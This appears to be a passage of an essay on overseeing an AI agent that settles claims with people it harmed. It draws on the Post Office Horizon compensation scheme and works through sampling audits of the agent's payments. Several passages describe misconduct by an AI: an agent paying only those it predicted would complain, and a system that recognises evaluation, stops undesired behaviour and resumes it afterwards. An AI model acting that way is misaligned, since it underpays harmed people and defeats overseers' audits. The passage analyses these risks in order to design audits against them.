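Professional advice can cost more than the loss. Legal Futures' *Senior lawyer “should decide if Post Office compensation is full and fair”* reports that the British government would spend up to 30,000 pounds per claimant on advice about the fixed sum in one of the Horizon schemes. That may be sensible for someone with a wrongful conviction, but it would be absurd for a claim the size of Mira's. An AI adviser from a different company might be the only affordable kind for her, and the overseer would have to make sure that it does not pass on what she tells it. Project Deal suggests that the adviser should also be about as capable as the payer's agent.

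None of this makes her weigh the money against the loss. After the harm has happened, the best way to do that is to give her a better alternative than a lawsuit if she refuses. For example, a refusal could automatically trigger a free independent valuation, and the company would have to pay the resulting sum within a month. In the formula for her acceptance threshold, $T = p\,d\,J - c$, her chance of winning $p$ would become 1, her cost $c$ would become zero, and the delay would hardly matter. The threshold would rise to roughly the valuation she expects.

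Mira would expect at least 4,000 dollars, so she could refuse 1,500 if a small advance covered her rent for the month. If she then accepted an offer of 4,500, the overseer could infer that she did not expect a valuer to find much more. Her acceptance would be evidence about the losses she knew of, but not about the search results. Most of these valuations would never take place, because a company that expects one has a reason to make a proper offer first. A harmed party has to know that she can refuse, and some people will find refusing hard even then.

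Whoever values the claims needs independence as much as skill. In the main Horizon scheme, lawyers acting for the Post Office assessed the claims. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the inquiry, called it "a serious omission" that for nearly five years no completely independent person had the job of securing a full and fair settlement or, if necessary, imposing one. Legal Futures reports that he recommended giving a senior lawyer the power to ensure first offers were full and fair. In October 2025, the UK Government's *Government responds to Horizon Inquiry report recommendations* announced that Sir Gary Hickinbottom would oversee the scheme in that role. The government also said it would consider setting up an independent body to manage redress in future scandals.

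Replacing the payer's lawyers with an independent assessor might add little to the total cost, though companies may object that independent valuers are expensive. Assessment by the payer also costs money. By early December 2024, the Post Office had paid its law firm 67 million pounds for work on the scheme, about a ninth of the roughly 600 million pounds the scheme had paid out when the inquiry reported in 2025.

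### Auditing a sample

An overseer can value the losses behind a sample of accepted payments instead of all of them. If each valuation costs 400 dollars, checking 1,000 payments would cost 400,000 dollars, while checking 60 would cost 24,000. The statistics for this kind of sampling are standard, but applying them to an agent's settlements is a new proposal.

Suppose the overseer draws 60 of the 1,000 payments at random, an independent valuer examines them, and none is too low. If a share $u$ of all the payments were too low, the chance of drawing 60 adequate ones would be about $(1-u)^{60}$. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

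$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

If 5 percent or more of the payments were too low, a sample of 60 with no low payments would turn up less than one time in twenty. The 95 percent upper bound on the share underpaid is therefore about 5 percent, or 50 of the 1,000. The exact figure is 47, because the overseer draws from only 1,000 payments and never draws the same one twice. The true share could easily be zero. If the valuer finds one low payment among the 60, the bound rises to about 7.7 percent. To lower the bound to 1 percent, the valuer would have to examine about 260 payments and find none too low.

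The bound applies to the number of people underpaid, not the amount of money. Suppose ten of the 1,000 people have an injury like Joan's spinal damage, and each is 185,000 dollars short. A sample of 60 has a 54 percent chance of missing all ten, who are underpaid by 1.85 million dollars in total. Sampling more of the large payments would not help, because someone with a huge uncompensated loss may well have received a small payment. It would be better to draw extra cases from people who went to hospital, closed their business or complained.

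A sample of settlements leaves out people who never received an offer. Suppose the agent harmed 1,250 people and paid only 1,000 of them, either because it did not notice the rest or because it predicted they would not complain. Even if every payment was adequate, a fifth of the people it harmed got nothing. To find them, the overseer has to sample the agent's actions as well as its settlements. In the warehouse, that means picking delayed orders from the shipping records and asking what happened to each seller.

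The calculation also assumes that the valuer catches every underpayment. If the valuer catches only 60 percent of them, the bound rises from 4.9 to about 8 percent. If every valuation omits the same kind of loss, such as lower placement in search results, even a large clean sample provides no evidence about underpayments of that kind.

Finally, the agent may behave differently when it expects an audit. The European Commission mentions a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. The overseer should therefore draw the sample after the agent has made its payments, and in a way the agent cannot predict. An audit that finds no problems also applies only to the version of the agent that made those payments, because the agent may bargain quite differently after further training.

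When an audit finds a low payment, the overseer should correct it and check every other payment that could have the same error. For example, if the valuer discovers that the agent left the search results out of Mira's payment, the agent probably left them out for every other seller whose orders it delayed.
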